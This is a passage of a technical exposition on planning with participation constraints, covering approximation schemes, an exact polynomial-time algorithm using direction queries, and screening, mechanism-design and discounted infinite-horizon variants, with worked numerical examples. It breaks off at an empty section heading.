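A concave curve with a billion pieces must have many neighbouring pieces with nearly the same slope, so a much simpler curve can approximate it closely. Suppose the planner's rewards are between −1 and 1, so its onward values are between $-n$ and $n$. After computing each state's curve, the planner keeps only the points where the curve crosses horizontal lines spaced $\varepsilon/n$ apart, and joins these points with straight pieces.

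For $A_{31}$, lines 0.1 apart leave 11 points and ten pieces. The new curve is at most about 0.025 below the old one.

The planner must also keep the two ends of each curve, which the printed version of this step can drop. A curve that lies entirely between two lines crosses neither of them and would disappear. Losing just the right-hand end can also be serious, because it removes the largest promise the planner can make. For example, if the ride before J left the driver worse off by 1, the company could make up for it only by assigning the pleasant ride for certain, which is the right-hand end of J's curve. Keeping the ends adds at most two points per curve.

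The error and the running time can then be worked out in four steps:

1. Between two neighbouring kept points, the true curve stays within one gap between lines, except near its peak, where it rises above the highest line it crosses by less than one gap. Rounding therefore lowers it by at most $\varepsilon/n$ anywhere.
2. Errors from later states carry over as a weighted average, so merging doesn't increase them. Each state on the way back adds at most $\varepsilon/n$, and the total is at most $\varepsilon$.
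3. There are about $2n^2/\varepsilon$ lines. A concave curve crosses each line at most twice, once going up and once going down, so every rounded curve has $O(n^2/\varepsilon)$ pieces.
4. Merging up to $n$ such curves handles $O(n^3/\varepsilon)$ pieces, and finding the next piece takes $O(\log n)$ time with a sorted queue. With $m$ actions in total over all states, the running time is
$$O\!\left(\frac{m\,n^3 \log n}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

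This is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, because its running time is polynomial in both the problem size and $1/\varepsilon$. Halving the permitted error doubles the running time.

The resulting plan still satisfies every participation constraint exactly. Each kept point corresponds to a real plan, with the participant's value unchanged, and joining two points corresponds to mixing two such plans. Rounding only discards some of the planner's options, so all of the error is in the planner's value.

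Rounding the participant's values instead would be risky. At H, the best plan gives the driver an onward value of exactly 0, so rounding the repayment down even slightly would make the driver leave. Bošanský and colleagues also round only the leader's payoff in their approximation scheme, because the scheme has to predict the follower's choices correctly.

Ling and colleagues describe two ways in which a small error in a curve can greatly reduce the leader's payoff. The first is an "unfulfillable promise". In their example, the leader relies on the approximate curve and promises the follower 1 at a point where the follower can get at most slightly less than 1. The follower sees this and exits, and the leader gets −10 instead of the expected 4.5. The second is a "costly promise", which the leader can keep only by losing 30, when a slightly smaller promise would mean losing only 1. This happens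 where the true curve is very steep, which is why they advise against putting a grid on the follower's values.

For games too large to search completely, they train a neural network to predict the curves. The network represents each curve by a few points and can place them only within the range of values the follower can get, which rules out unfulfillable promises even before training is complete. To avoid promises that greatly reduce the leader's payoff, training reduces the largest vertical gap between each predicted curve and the one computed from its successors' curves. A large error over a narrow range would barely change the average gap. If the largest gap is at most $\varepsilon$ for every curve, the leader's loss is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the depth of the game.

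Gan and Mandal round in the opposite direction. They put a grid on both reward and cost and enlarge each set of achievable values until its corners lie on the grid. The enlarged sets keep every achievable value but also include some that no feasible policy can achieve, so the final policy may exceed each cost limit by a small amount $\delta$. That may be acceptable for a limit on expected delays, but not for a participant who leaves as soon as the onward value drops below 0. The planner could tighten every limit by $\delta$ in advance, but this could lose a lot of reward where the trade-off is steep.

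### When the exact method is already fast

Some problems don't need rounding. If the process takes at most $H$ steps and each step has its own set of states, the exact algorithm runs in time

$$O\big((m_0 n)^H \log n\big).$$

This is polynomial for any fixed $H$, but only useful when $H$ is very small. With 100 states and five actions in each, $(m_0 n)^H$ is 125 million for three steps and about $10^{27}$ for ten.

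The exact method is also fast, even over long horizons, for problems with what *Planning with Participation Constraints* calls "definitive decisions". In these problems, each state has at most one action that lets the process continue, and every other action ends it immediately. The continuing action can have any transition probabilities, and the rewards can take any values.

This is because new slopes are rare in such problems. Merging, shifting and cutting never create a new slope. Taking the envelope can create new slopes, but here it combines only one merged curve with a few single points, one for each action that ends the process. Adding a point to a concave curve creates at most two new slopes, one on each side of the point, so the whole problem has at most $2m$ different slopes. A concave curve uses each slope at most once, so no curve has more than $2m$ pieces, and the algorithm takes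 $O(m^2 \log n)$ time.

The driver example has this property, because both rides at J end the process and the earlier states have only one way to continue. The example with a billion pieces lacks it, because the company in $A_{k+1}$ chooses between two ways to continue. Each way gives a curve with many pieces, and the envelope of the two curves can create a new slope wherever it passes from one to the other.

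### Screening candidates who may give up

Screening policies are an example of definitive decisions. Suppose a crowdsourcing company wants to admit only qualified workers to a demanding job. Each applicant is either good or bad, and neither the company nor the applicant knows which. A good applicant passes any given test with probability $q_g$, and a bad one with a lower probability $q_b$. More tests give the company better information, but each one takes the applicant's time, and applicants drop out if they expect to lose by continuing.

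The state is the number of passes $i$ and fails $j$ so far, since these determine how likely the applicant is to be good. If $\mu$ is this probability before any tests, it becomes

$$\beta(i,j) = \frac{\mu\, q_g^{\,i} (1-q_g)^j}{\mu\, q_g^{\,i} (1-q_g)^j + (1-\mu)\, q_b^{\,i} (1-q_b)^j}.$$

Accepting a good applicant is worth $u_g > 0$ to the company, and accepting a bad one is worth $u_b < 0$. The applicant gets 1 for being accepted and pays $c$ for each test. The company has three actions in each state:

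| Action | Applicant's reward | Company's expected reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 1 | $\beta u_g + (1-\beta) u_b$ | the process ends |
| reject | 0 | 0 | the process ends |
| test again | $-c$ | 0 | pass with probability $\beta q_g + (1-\beta) q_b$, otherwise fail |

Consider a case with at most one test. Let half of all applicants be good, with $q_g = 0.8$, $q_b = 0.2$, $u_g = 1$ and $u_b = -1$. Half of all applicants then pass the test. Accepting an applicant who passes is worth 0.6 to the company, and accepting one who fails is worth −0.6.

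The curve after a pass runs from $(0,0)$ up to $(1, 0.6)$, and the curve after a fail runs from $(0,0)$ down to $(1,-0.6)$. Merging them gives a curve from $(0,0)$ through $(0.5, 0.3)$ to $(1,0)$, which then shifts left by $c$. At the curve's peak, the company accepts everyone who passes and nobody who fails.

If $c = 0.1$, the peak is at $(0.4, 0.3)$ and applicants are willing to take the test. If $c = 0.6$, the peak is at $(-0.1, 0.3)$ and they refuse. The company then has to move along the falling piece until the applicant's value reaches 0, where the company's value is 0.24. It does this by accepting one in five of those who fail.

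If applicants can't leave after the draw, the company can do slightly better than the 0.24 plan by accepting one applicant in eleven at random without a test, testing the rest and rejecting everyone who fails. Before the draw, an applicant expects exactly 0 from this plan, and the company expects about 0.27. If applicants can leave after the draw, the 0.24 plan is the right one, because an applicant who hears that there will be a test expects −0.1 and drops out.

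Easing the standard for people about to give up is also optimal in a continuous version of the problem. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, studies a regulator who decides whether to approve a drug, while the drug company pays for the trials and can stop them at any time. Under the optimal policy, the regulator starts with a fixed threshold of evidence for approval. When the results become so poor that the company would otherwise stop, the regulator lowers the threshold just enough to keep the trials going, and lowers it again each time the evidence reaches a new low. It never raises the threshold, and it rejects the drug if the evidence falls to a fixed lower limit.

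The decision therefore depends on both the current evidence and the worst evidence so far. A drug that recovers from poor early results needs less evidence for approval than one that never had them, even though the poor results no longer affect how likely the drug is to work. A drug approved after a long trial is more likely to be ineffective than one approved quickly. If the company could refuse only at the start, a fixed threshold would be optimal, so the changing standard comes entirely from the company's right to stop later.

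In the discrete version with at most $N$ tests, there are $(N+1)(N+2)/2$ combinations of pass and fail counts, with three actions for each. The exact algorithm therefore takes $O(N^4 \log N)$ time. For 50 tests there are 1,326 combinations, compared with about $10^{15}$ possible sequences of results.

Without a limit on the number of tests, there are infinitely many states. Applicants may keep going for a long time, since the cost of past tests doesn't affect whether the next one is worthwhile. *Planning with Participation Constraints* shows that the company loses little by stopping after $N$ tests, if its gains and losses from accepting someone are at most 1:

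1. Under the best unlimited policy, an applicant's expected total is at least 0 at the start. Being accepted is worth only 1, so the expected cost of the tests is at most 1, and the expected number of tests is at most $1/c$.
2. By Markov's inequality, the probability of reaching $N$ tests is then at most $1/(cN)$.
3. Suppose the company simply rejects everyone who is still undecided after $N$ tests. This changes the outcome with probability at most $1/(cN)$ and costs the company at most 2 each time, or $2/(cN)$ in expectation.
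4. Applicants might now drop out earlier, because they have less to look forward to. To prevent this, the company accepts applicants at the limit with just enough probability to restore the onward value they had under the original policy. This costs it at most another $2/(cN)$.

The total loss is at most $4/(cN)$. For example, if a test costs an applicant 1% of the value of the job, a limit of 4,000 tests guarantees a loss of at most 0.1.

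To keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, the company can therefore set $N = 4/(c\varepsilon)$ and run the exact algorithm. For a fixed $c$, this takes $O(\varepsilon^{-4} \log(1/\varepsilon))$ time. The paper's theorem gives a weaker bound with $\varepsilon^{-8}$, but the better one follows directly from the paper's results.

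## An exact method that runs in polynomial time

The exact algorithm in Zhang and colleagues' second 2022 paper computes individual points on the curves and needs to store only one for each state.

### Height and direction queries

A height query takes a value $x$ for the participant and returns $f_s(x)$, the planner's best value at that $x$. A direction query takes a weight $\lambda$ on the participant's value and returns the point $(x,y)$ on the curve that maximizes $y + \lambda x$. This is where a line of slope $-\lambda$, lowered from above, first touches the curve. Raising $\lambda$ moves the point to the right or leaves it where it is.

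Each query can be answered using the other. If $h_s(\lambda)$ is the highest score in direction $\lambda$, no point on the curve lies above the touching line, and because the curve is concave, the lowest such line at $x$ gives the exact height:

$$f_s(x) = \min_\lambda \big[h_s(\lambda) - \lambda x\big].$$

To find the height at $x$, the planner searches for the right $\lambda$ by repeatedly halving an interval. The value of $\lambda$ is too low if a direction query returns a point to the left of $x$, and too high if it returns a point to the right. Once the two nearest points are the ends of the same straight piece, the height at $x$ lies on the line between them.

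Conversely, a planner who can compute heights can find the best point in a direction. The score $f_s(x) + \lambda x$ has a single peak, so comparing the scores at two values of $x$ shows which way to move. This search would take many height queries, but the algorithm needs only the height at 0.

### One stored point for each state

Direction queries are easy to answer by working backwards, because the score of a weighted sum of points is the weighted sum of their scores. The best point after an action is therefore the weighted average of the best points in the possible next states, plus the immediate rewards. The planner doesn't have to merge pieces or decide how to divide the participant's value among those states.

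Let $q_{s'}(\lambda)$ be the best point in a later state $s'$. Before the cut at 0, the best point in $s$ is the highest-scoring of

$$\big(g(s,a),\, r(s,a)\big) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, q_{s'}(\lambda)$$

over all actions $a$. This is the same calculation as in an ordinary MDP with reward $r + \lambda g$, except that the planner keeps track of both parties' values.

The cut keeps this point if the participant's value there is at least 0 and removes it if the value is negative. Moving right from the peak of a concave curve never raises the score, so if the peak is removed, the best remaining point is the leftmost one, $(0, f_s(0))$, called the corner of $s$. The corner doesn't depend on $\lambda$, so the planner can compute it once and reuse it.

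The algorithm has three nested loops:

1. The outer loop goes through the states from last to first and finds each state's corner.
2. For each state $s$, a search over $\lambda$ looks for the piece of the uncut curve that crosses $x = 0$.
3. For each $\lambda$ in the search, an inner pass works back from the terminal state to $s$ and computes the best point in every state on the way. Wherever the participant's value would be negative, it uses the stored corner instead.

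The search can be limited to $\lambda \ge 0$. If $\lambda = 0$ returns a point where the participant's value is at least 0, so does every higher $\lambda$, and there is no need to compute a corner for that state. Otherwise, a large enough $\lambda$ returns such a point, because the "end" action is always available and gives the participant 0. Once all the corners are known, a final query with $\lambda = 0$ at the initial state gives the planner's best value.

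In the driver example, J needs no corner because the driver's value there is never negative. The best point at J is $(0,1)$ for $\lambda < 1$ and $(1,0)$ for $\lambda > 1$. Adding the hard ride's rewards gives $(-\tfrac12, 2)$ and $(\tfrac12, 1)$ at H. These are the ends of the piece that crosses 0, and mixing them equally gives the corner $(0, 1.5)$.

At E, $\lambda = 0$ returns $(\tfrac12, 1)$, so no corner is needed. The final query at the start also uses $\lambda = 0$. At H, this query would pick $(-\tfrac12, 2)$, but that point gives the driver a negative value, so the pass uses the corner $(0, 1.5)$ instead. Averaging $(0, 1.5)$ and $(\tfrac12, 1)$ gives $(\tfrac14, 1.25)$, the same result as the full curves.

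The search takes more steps when a curve has several pieces. Suppose a ride costs the driver 2.5, earns the company nothing and leads to state A from the merging example, whose curve runs from $(0,4)$ through $(2,3)$ to $(3,1)$. The uncut curve before the ride then has turning points at $(-2.5, 4)$, $(-0.5, 3)$ and $(0.5, 1)$.

| $\lambda$ | Point returned | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2.5, 4) | raises $\lambda$ |
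| 5 | (0.5, 1) | lowers $\lambda$ |
| 2.5 | (0.5, 1) | lowers $\lambda$ |
| 1.25 | (−0.5, 3) | tests the line between the last two points |
| 2 | (−0.5, 3) or (0.5, 1), tied | stops |

The line between $(-0.5, 3)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ has slope −2, so both points score 2 when $\lambda = 2$. No point scores higher, so the line is part of the curve. The corner is halfway along the line, at $(0, 2)$.

### Why the order matters

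A planner could also compute corners only when a query needs them. A search at the first state would then run, say, 30 direction queries. Each of these might need a corner at the next state, which would take another 30 queries, and so on. Ten such states in a row could require $30^{10}$ queries, or about 600 trillion.

Saving the results of earlier queries wouldn't prevent this, since each search may use different values of $\lambda$. But corners don't depend on $\lambda$. By the time the outer loop reaches a state, the algorithm has stored the corners of all later states, so a direction query takes a single pass. If each search takes $K$ steps, the whole algorithm takes about $K m n^2$ arithmetic operations for $n$ states and $m$ actions in total.

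### Why the search stops

It remains to show that $K$ is polynomial. Halving an interval would take too long if a curve could have two pieces with almost identical slopes, so the proof limits how close two different slopes can be by bounding the denominators of the points' coordinates.

Suppose all rewards and probabilities are fractions with a common denominator $D$. Each step back through the states multiplies by a probability once, so the participant's value at any turning point is a multiple of $1/X$, where $X = D^n$. The corners don't increase this denominator because the participant's value there is 0.

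The planner's values are less simple, because a corner's height is a weighted average of two other heights. If the neighbouring points have participant values $x_1 < 0 \le x_2$, the height is

$$\frac{x_2\, y_1 - x_1\, y_2}{x_2 - x_1}.$$

The weights depend only on the participant's values, whose denominators are already bounded, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ share a common denominator. Each corner therefore multiplies the denominator of the heights by one more bounded factor. There are at most $n$ corners, so all heights are multiples of $1/M$ for an $M$ with polynomially many digits.

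A slope is a height difference divided by a width. If no curve is wider than $W$, two different slopes on a curve differ by at least

$$\frac{1}{W^2 X M}.$$

Once the search interval is narrower than this, it contains at most one slope, and the two points found lie on the same piece. The number of halvings is the logarithm of the product of the starting interval's length and $W^2 X M$, so it grows with the number of digits in these quantities and is polynomial.

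State $A_{31}$ in the last section had over a billion pieces, but their slopes run from 0 to −2 in steps of $2^{-29}$. If a ride that costs the driver 1/3 leads to $A_{31}$, the planner can find the right piece by binary search on the slope, which takes about 30 steps, each with a pass over about sixty states.

### What the best plans look like

The algorithm also shows that optimal plans can be deterministic except where a participation constraint binds, in which case the planner mixes two options.

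The plan starts with $\lambda = 0$, so the planner considers only its own reward and always takes a single best action. When it reaches a state where the participant's onward value would be negative, it switches to the corner, which gives the participant exactly 0, and flips a coin between the two ends of the piece that crosses 0. It then acts deterministically again, with $\lambda$ equal to the steepness of that piece.

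In the driver example, $\lambda$ stays at 0 after the easy ride, so the company assigns the profitable ride. At H the constraint binds and $\lambda$ rises to 1. The company is then indifferent between the two possible last rides, so it uses the coin to choose.

The weight on the participant, $\lambda$, never falls during a run. When a constraint binds, the current $\lambda$ has produced a point to the left of 0, so reaching 0 requires a $\lambda$ at least as high. Larger losses require larger weights. For example, before state A, a ride on which the driver loses 1 raises $\lambda$ to 1/2, while the ride on which the driver loses 2.5 raises it to 2. Similarly, McClellan's drug regulator only lowers the approval threshold and never raises it.

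Besides the current state, the planner needs to remember only where a constraint last bound and how the coin landed there. Earlier events don't matter because the participant's onward value was reset to exactly 0 when that constraint bound. With $n$ states, the planner has at most $2n + 1$ possible memories, counting the one where no constraint has bound yet. A table of polynomial size can therefore describe an optimal plan, even though the number of histories is exponential.

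### Several allowed intervals

The same approach works when onward values must lie in one of several intervals, which may differ between states. The planner stores the curve's height at both ends of each interval instead of only at 0. If a direction query returns a point in a gap between intervals, the best allowed point is one of the two interval ends next to the gap, so the planner compares their scores. The search must also allow negative $\lambda$, because an upper limit can bind where the curve is still rising.

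For example, suppose state A allows the participant values from 0 to 1, or exactly 3. With $\lambda = 1$, the best point on the full curve is $(2,3)$, which is in the gap between 1 and 3. The nearest allowed points on either side are $(1, 3.5)$, with a score of 4.5, and $(3, 1)$, with a score of 4, so the query returns $(1, 3.5)$.

If "end" isn't available or allowed, a state may have no feasible plan. The planner then has to rule out every action that could lead to that state.

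Gaps also cause a difficulty that single intervals don't, because the average of two allowed values can fall in a gap. Suppose a rule requires the driver's onward value at J to be either 0 or at least 3/4. If the company flips its coin in secret, a driver who comes from H has an onward value of 1/2, which breaks the rule. If it announces the result when the driver arrives at J, the value is 0 or 1, and the plan is still worth 1.25. A company that can't make such announcements has to give a driver from H an onward value of 3/4, which lowers the company's value to 1.125.

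In general, the method needs announced coin flips when there are gaps. Without the coin flips, the problem is NP-hard again. In the knapsack problem, for instance, a rule could allow only the two onward values for taking and skipping an item, which would stop the planner from mixing the two.

Gan and Mandal's limits on onward cost are single intervals, so they don't need announcements. For a process with a fixed end and no discounting, the exact method meets such limits with no violation. Gan and Mandal's algorithm permits a violation of up to $\delta$ and a loss of reward of up to $\varepsilon$, and it takes time polynomial in $1/\delta$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

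*Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (2024) also uses direction queries, but for games in which two players take turns acting. Its procedure stores a point for each state-action pair. If a query's result would give the player whose turn it is less than the stored value, the procedure uses the stored point instead.

### When the participant knows more than the planner

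So far, the planner has always seen the true state. Suppose instead that the company has to ask the driver whether the first ride was hard or easy, and learns its earnings only later. Under the 1.25 plan, every driver would report a hard ride to get the coin flip at J.

To make honest reporting worthwhile, the company has to offer the same chance of a pleasant ride after either report. That chance must be at least 1/2 to keep drivers who had the hard ride, so the company earns 1.0, the same as without memory. Cancelling some rides that drivers report as hard would make false reports less attractive, but it would cost the company more than it saves.

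Requiring truthful reports adds a constraint for each pair of a true state and a false report. After every history, telling the truth must be worth at least as much to the participant as any lie. Planning with memory was easy because the planner could choose what happens after each report independently. The new constraints remove that independence, because a generous response to one report may tempt participants in other states to make it.

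A single onward value is also no longer enough to describe what the planner has promised. After the participant lies, the true state differs from the one the planner has on record, and the same promise may be worth different amounts in the two states. The planner therefore has to track the promise's value in every state the participant might be in.

Promises can also help a planner get honest reports. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues, 2014) studies a seller who offers one item today and another later to the same buyer, who knows only today's valuation. In one example, the buyer values today's item at $2^i$ with probability $2^{-i}$, for $i$ up to $n$, and the later item is worth $N = 2^n$ on average. If the seller sets a separate price for each item, the expected revenue is less than 4, however large $n$ is.

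The seller can earn $n$ by charging the buyer's full reported value $v$ today and giving away the later item with probability $v/N$. That chance is worth $v$ to the buyer, so it exactly offsets today's price. The buyer gains nothing by lying and never loses by taking part.

Finding the best plan of this kind is much harder in general. Papadimitriou and colleagues prove that finding the seller's best deterministic mechanism is strongly NP-hard, even with one buyer and two items. Their proof encodes the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two directly connected. Each point becomes a possible type of buyer, and the seller has a preferred pair of prices for each type. Offering the preferred pairs to two connected types would give one of them a reason to lie, so the seller can use these pairs only for a set of types with no two connected.

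"Strongly" means that the problem is hard even when all the numbers in it are small, unlike the knapsack problem behind the earlier result on deterministic policies. If the mechanism can randomise, linear programming finds the best one in polynomial time, even for many days and any fixed number of buyers.

Randomising is not enough if the planner's actions also affect later states and the horizon is long. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, prove that it is then NP-hard to guarantee more than a fraction 7/8 of the planner's best value. Their proof encodes the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a logical formula as possible:

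1. The process picks one of the clauses at random, and only the participant sees which.
2. At each step, the planner sets one variable to true or false. It earns 1 the first time this makes the hidden clause true, and nothing otherwise.
3. The participant earns 1 minus the planner's reward at each step.

The participant's rewards are never negative, so it never has a reason to leave, and all of the difficulty comes from the reports. The two parties' interests are exactly opposed, so the planner can't benefit from anything the participant reports. The planner therefore has to choose one assignment for all clauses, and its best value is the largest fraction of clauses that any assignment satisfies.

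Every assignment satisfies exactly three of the four clauses "$x_1$ or $x_2$", "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", "not $x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not $x_1$ or not $x_2$", so the planner's best value is 3/4. A planner who could see the clause would always earn 1 without having to solve a hard problem.

For short horizons, Zhang and Conitzer give a linear program with variables for every history. It has about $|S|^{T+1}|A|^T$ variables for $T$ steps, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. With ten states and five actions, the program has about a million variables for three steps and $10^{18}$ for ten.

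In two-step experiments on random problems where the planner and participant had directly opposed interests, a planner who ignored the participant's incentives got less than 20% of what it would have earned from an honest participant in the larger problems. The best truthful plan got about 70%.

Long horizons are manageable if the participant cares only about the current step. Promises about the future then have no effect, so the planner needs to remember only the previous state and action. As a result, the running time grows linearly with the number of steps.

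Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems*, consider a more general setting in which both parties have private information and both act. This problem is PSPACE-hard, but it becomes easier if, after each step, both parties learn the true state and everything that happened. A lie then misleads the planner for only one step, and the participant's promised value can again be a single number. Under this condition, Gan and colleagues compute a plan within $\varepsilon$ of the best in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, and the plan keeps honest reporting exactly optimal for the participant. If only the planner learns this information, the problem is still PSPACE-hard.

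## Problems with no fixed end

The exact method works backwards from the last step, but many processes have no last step. A subscription, for example, continues until someone ends it. The usual model lets the process run forever and discounts later rewards. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the participant's onward value is

$$V_g^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k\, g(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) \,\Big|\, h\Big],$$

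and the participation constraint still requires it to be at least 0 after every history. The process can now return to earlier states, so a state's trade-off curve may depend on itself, and the planner has no curve to start from.

### The driver example, repeated

Suppose the driver example restarts after its last ride, and each round counts 0.8 times as much as the one before, with no discounting within a round. Each round is worth 1.5 to the company and the driver combined, so the whole process is worth $1.5/(1-0.8) = 7.5$. The company gets whatever the driver doesn't, so it wants the driver's onward value at the start of a round, $x$, to be as low as the constraint allows.

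A driver who draws the easy ride needs no repayment and has an onward value of $\tfrac12 + 0.8x$. A driver who draws the hard ride has $-\tfrac12 + 0.8x$ before any repayment, and the company has to raise this to 0. The lowest possible $x$ therefore satisfies

$$x = \tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 + 0.8x\right),$$

which gives $x = 5/12$. The company's value is $7.5 - 5/12$, or about 7.08.

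At H, the driver's incentive to stay now comes mostly from future easy rides. Later rounds are worth $0.8 \times 5/12 = 1/3$ to the driver, so the company only has to add 1/6. It assigns the pleasant ride at J with probability 1/6 after a hard ride, instead of 1/2. If it kept flipping a fair coin as in the one-round plan, it would earn only $1.25/0.2 = 6.25$.

This calculation is short because every round begins in the same state and has the same total value. Most problems have neither property.

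### Cutting the process off

Zhang and colleagues reduce the endless problem to one with a fixed end:

1. Choose a number of steps $T$ large enough that the planner's rewards after step $T$ hardly matter.
2. Find the policy that is best for the participant, ignoring the planner's rewards. This is an ordinary MDP, and some memoryless policy is optimal for every starting state.
3. Make a copy of each state for each of the first $T$ steps, and multiply the rewards at step $t$ by the discount factor to the power $t$.
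4. Add the participant's expected value from the second step's policy as a lump sum at the end, and solve this finite problem with the exact method.
5. Follow the resulting plan for $T$ steps, then switch to the participant's best policy forever.

The two parties can have different discount factors, $\gamma_r$ for the planner and $\gamma_g$ for the participant, because the third step scales their rewards separately. Scaling doesn't affect the participation constraint, because multiplying the onward value at step $t$ by the positive number $\gamma_g^t$ doesn't change whether it is at least 0.

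After step $T$, the participant gets the highest onward value available in every state, so the constraint holds in a state if some policy can meet it from that state. Before step $T$, the finite problem imposes the constraint directly and counts the lump sum towards it. The plan therefore meets every participation constraint exactly.

To bound the planner's loss, take the best policy for the endless problem and replace everything after step $T$ with the participant's best policy. This can only raise the participant's onward values, so the altered policy still meets every constraint. The finite problem allows it, which means that the planner earns at least as much in the first $T$ steps as under the true optimum. With rewards between −1 and 1, the planner can lose at most 2 per step after that, or in total

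$$\frac{2\gamma_r^T}{1-\gamma_r}.$$

For a loss of at most $\varepsilon$, it is enough that

$$T \ge \frac{\log\big(2/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma_r))\big)}{\log(1/\gamma_r)}.$$

If $\gamma_r = 0.9$, this is 73 steps for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 116 steps for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. Each extra decimal place of accuracy adds only about 22 steps, so the running time is polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Greater patience adds many more steps, and with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ the same two levels of accuracy take 986 and 1,444. Zhang and colleagues treat the discount factors as constants, so their bound does not show this growth.

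In the repeated driver example, the driver's best policy always assigns the pleasant ride and is worth 5 to the driver. With a cut-off after 15 rounds, the company loses only about 0.001 relative to the true optimum, although the general bound allows a loss of 0.35. However, the plan is odd in the last ten rounds before the cut-off. The company never compensates the driver for a hard ride in those rounds, because the prospect of pleasant rides forever after the cut-off is enough to keep the driver. The company can't avoid those pleasant rides by making a new plan at the cut-off, since the driver accepted the hard rides in return for them.

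Zhang and colleagues raise the broader worry that the plan might "unsustainably use up all the world's resources by round T". They reply that exponential discounting makes the later rounds nearly worthless in any case, so they blame discounting rather than their algorithm. This is only partly right, because a fully optimal policy gives the distant future a small weight, while the cut-off method gives the planner's rewards after step $T$ no weight at all. At step $T$, a planner using this method would destroy a fishery for any gain, however small. Adding the planner's own later value as a second lump sum would help, because the plan would then account for what each final state is worth to the planner under the participant's policy. The bound on the loss would stay the same.

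Because of the generous ending, the method also depends on the constraint being one-sided. If a rule also capped the participant's onward value, the participant's best policy might violate that cap.

### Updating sets of achievable values

Gan and Mandal limit the expected discounted cost remaining in each state $s$ to $\theta(s)$. Without choosing a cut-off, they compute the set $\mathcal V^*(s)$ of all pairs of expected reward and cost that feasible policies can achieve from $s$. The trade-off curve is the upper edge of this set when the planner's reward is on the vertical axis.

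They start with a guess for every state's set and improve all the guesses together. An update finds every pair that the planner can produce in state $s$ as follows:

1. Choose a probability for each action.
2. For each action and each possible next state, choose a pair from the next state's current set.
3. Average these pairs, multiply by $\gamma$ and add the immediate reward and cost.
4. Discard the result if its cost is above $\theta(s)$.

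The true sets are a fixed point of this update, meaning the update leaves them unchanged. In an ordinary discounted MDP, the corresponding update is a contraction. It shrinks the distance between any two guesses by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so there is only one fixed point and every starting guess leads to it. The update for sets isn't a contraction in general, and the starting guess matters.

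In a process with one state, one action, no reward, no cost and a cost limit of 0, the only achievable pair is $(0,0)$. If the initial guess contains only the pair $(0,1)$, the update changes its cost to $\gamma$, which is above the limit, and discards the pair. The set is then empty and stays empty, because the update builds new pairs only from existing ones. The empty set is therefore another fixed point, but it is incorrect because it leaves out $(0,0)$.

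A guess can also be too large. In the same process, the set of all pairs with a cost of at most 0 is also a fixed point. It includes a reward of 1, which the planner could promise by promising a reward of $1/\gamma$ at the next step, then $1/\gamma^2$, and so on, without ever delivering any reward. Limiting the size of the initial set rules this out. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, no discounted total can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value, so Gan and Mandal begin with the square of all pairs within that range.

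The proof then relies on the update being monotone. Enlarging the sets that go into it gives the planner more pairs to choose from, so no pair drops out of the result. The initial square contains the true set, and updating the square gives a smaller set inside it. Monotonicity ensures that each later update shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged, and never removes an achievable pair. The sets converge to the largest bounded fixed point, which is $\mathcal V^*$. Every pair in $\mathcal V^*$ is achievable because the planner can split it into an action and pairs for the next states, then split those pairs in the same way. After $k$ steps, any remaining error has weight $\gamma^k$.

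Gan and Majumdar developed the method for games in *Value-Set Iteration* (2025). They used it to find correlated equilibria, in which each player does best by following a recommended action. An empty set is less of a concern in games, because every one-shot game has a correlated equilibrium. The starting guess doesn't matter when the horizon is fixed, because similar sets can be built backwards from a last step at which everyone's value is known, as Gan and colleagues do.

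The cut-off method is the same kind of iteration from a different start. It begins with a single pair for each state, which the participant's best policy achieves. Because this pair is achievable, the sets grow from the inside instead of shrinking from the outside. For both methods, the next table shows the lowest value that the company appears able to give the driver at the start of a round in the repeated driver example.

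| Rounds worked back | Starting from the driver's best policy | Starting from a large set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | −10 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.638 | 0.406 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.417 |
| 15 | 0.418 | 0.417 |

Both columns approach 5/12. The numbers in the left-hand column correspond to plans the company can carry out. Those in the right-hand column are too low until they converge, so a company that stopped after two rounds and promised 0.25 could not keep its promise without losing drivers later. The right-hand column converges faster in this example, but Gan and Mandal's convergence theorem gives no rate.

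### The grid and its cost

To guarantee that the iteration stops, Gan and Mandal round each set outwards to a grid with spacing

$$\xi = (1-\gamma)\min\{\varepsilon,\, \delta/2\}.$$

The sets never grow, so every change removes at least one grid point from some state's set. Since there are finitely many grid points, the iteration must stop. Each step of the resulting policy can be off by at most $\xi$, so the total discounted error is at most $\xi/(1-\gamma) \le \varepsilon$. The policy's reward is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any exactly feasible policy earns. The policy can exceed a limit by at most $\xi + \xi/(1-\gamma) \le \delta$.

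The running time is polynomial but large. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the spacing is 0.01 and the grid has about 4 million points. The theoretical algorithm solves a linear program for every point in every state at every update. Making both errors ten times smaller multiplies the number of points by 100, while the cut-off method would need only 22 more steps.

Their implementation avoids testing most of these points. It keeps a polygon for each state and uses integer programming to search outwards from each side for a grid point that the polygon should include. If it finds one, it enlarges the polygon and searches again. On a problem with 4 states and 5 actions, the procedure converged after 37 iterations. That is far below the worst-case bound, but one run on a small problem doesn't show how the method scales.

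The main obstacle is that each additional cost function adds a dimension to the grid, so the number of points grows exponentially with the number of cost functions. In the example above, a second cost function would increase the number of points from 4 million to about 8 billion.

### Recursive contracts

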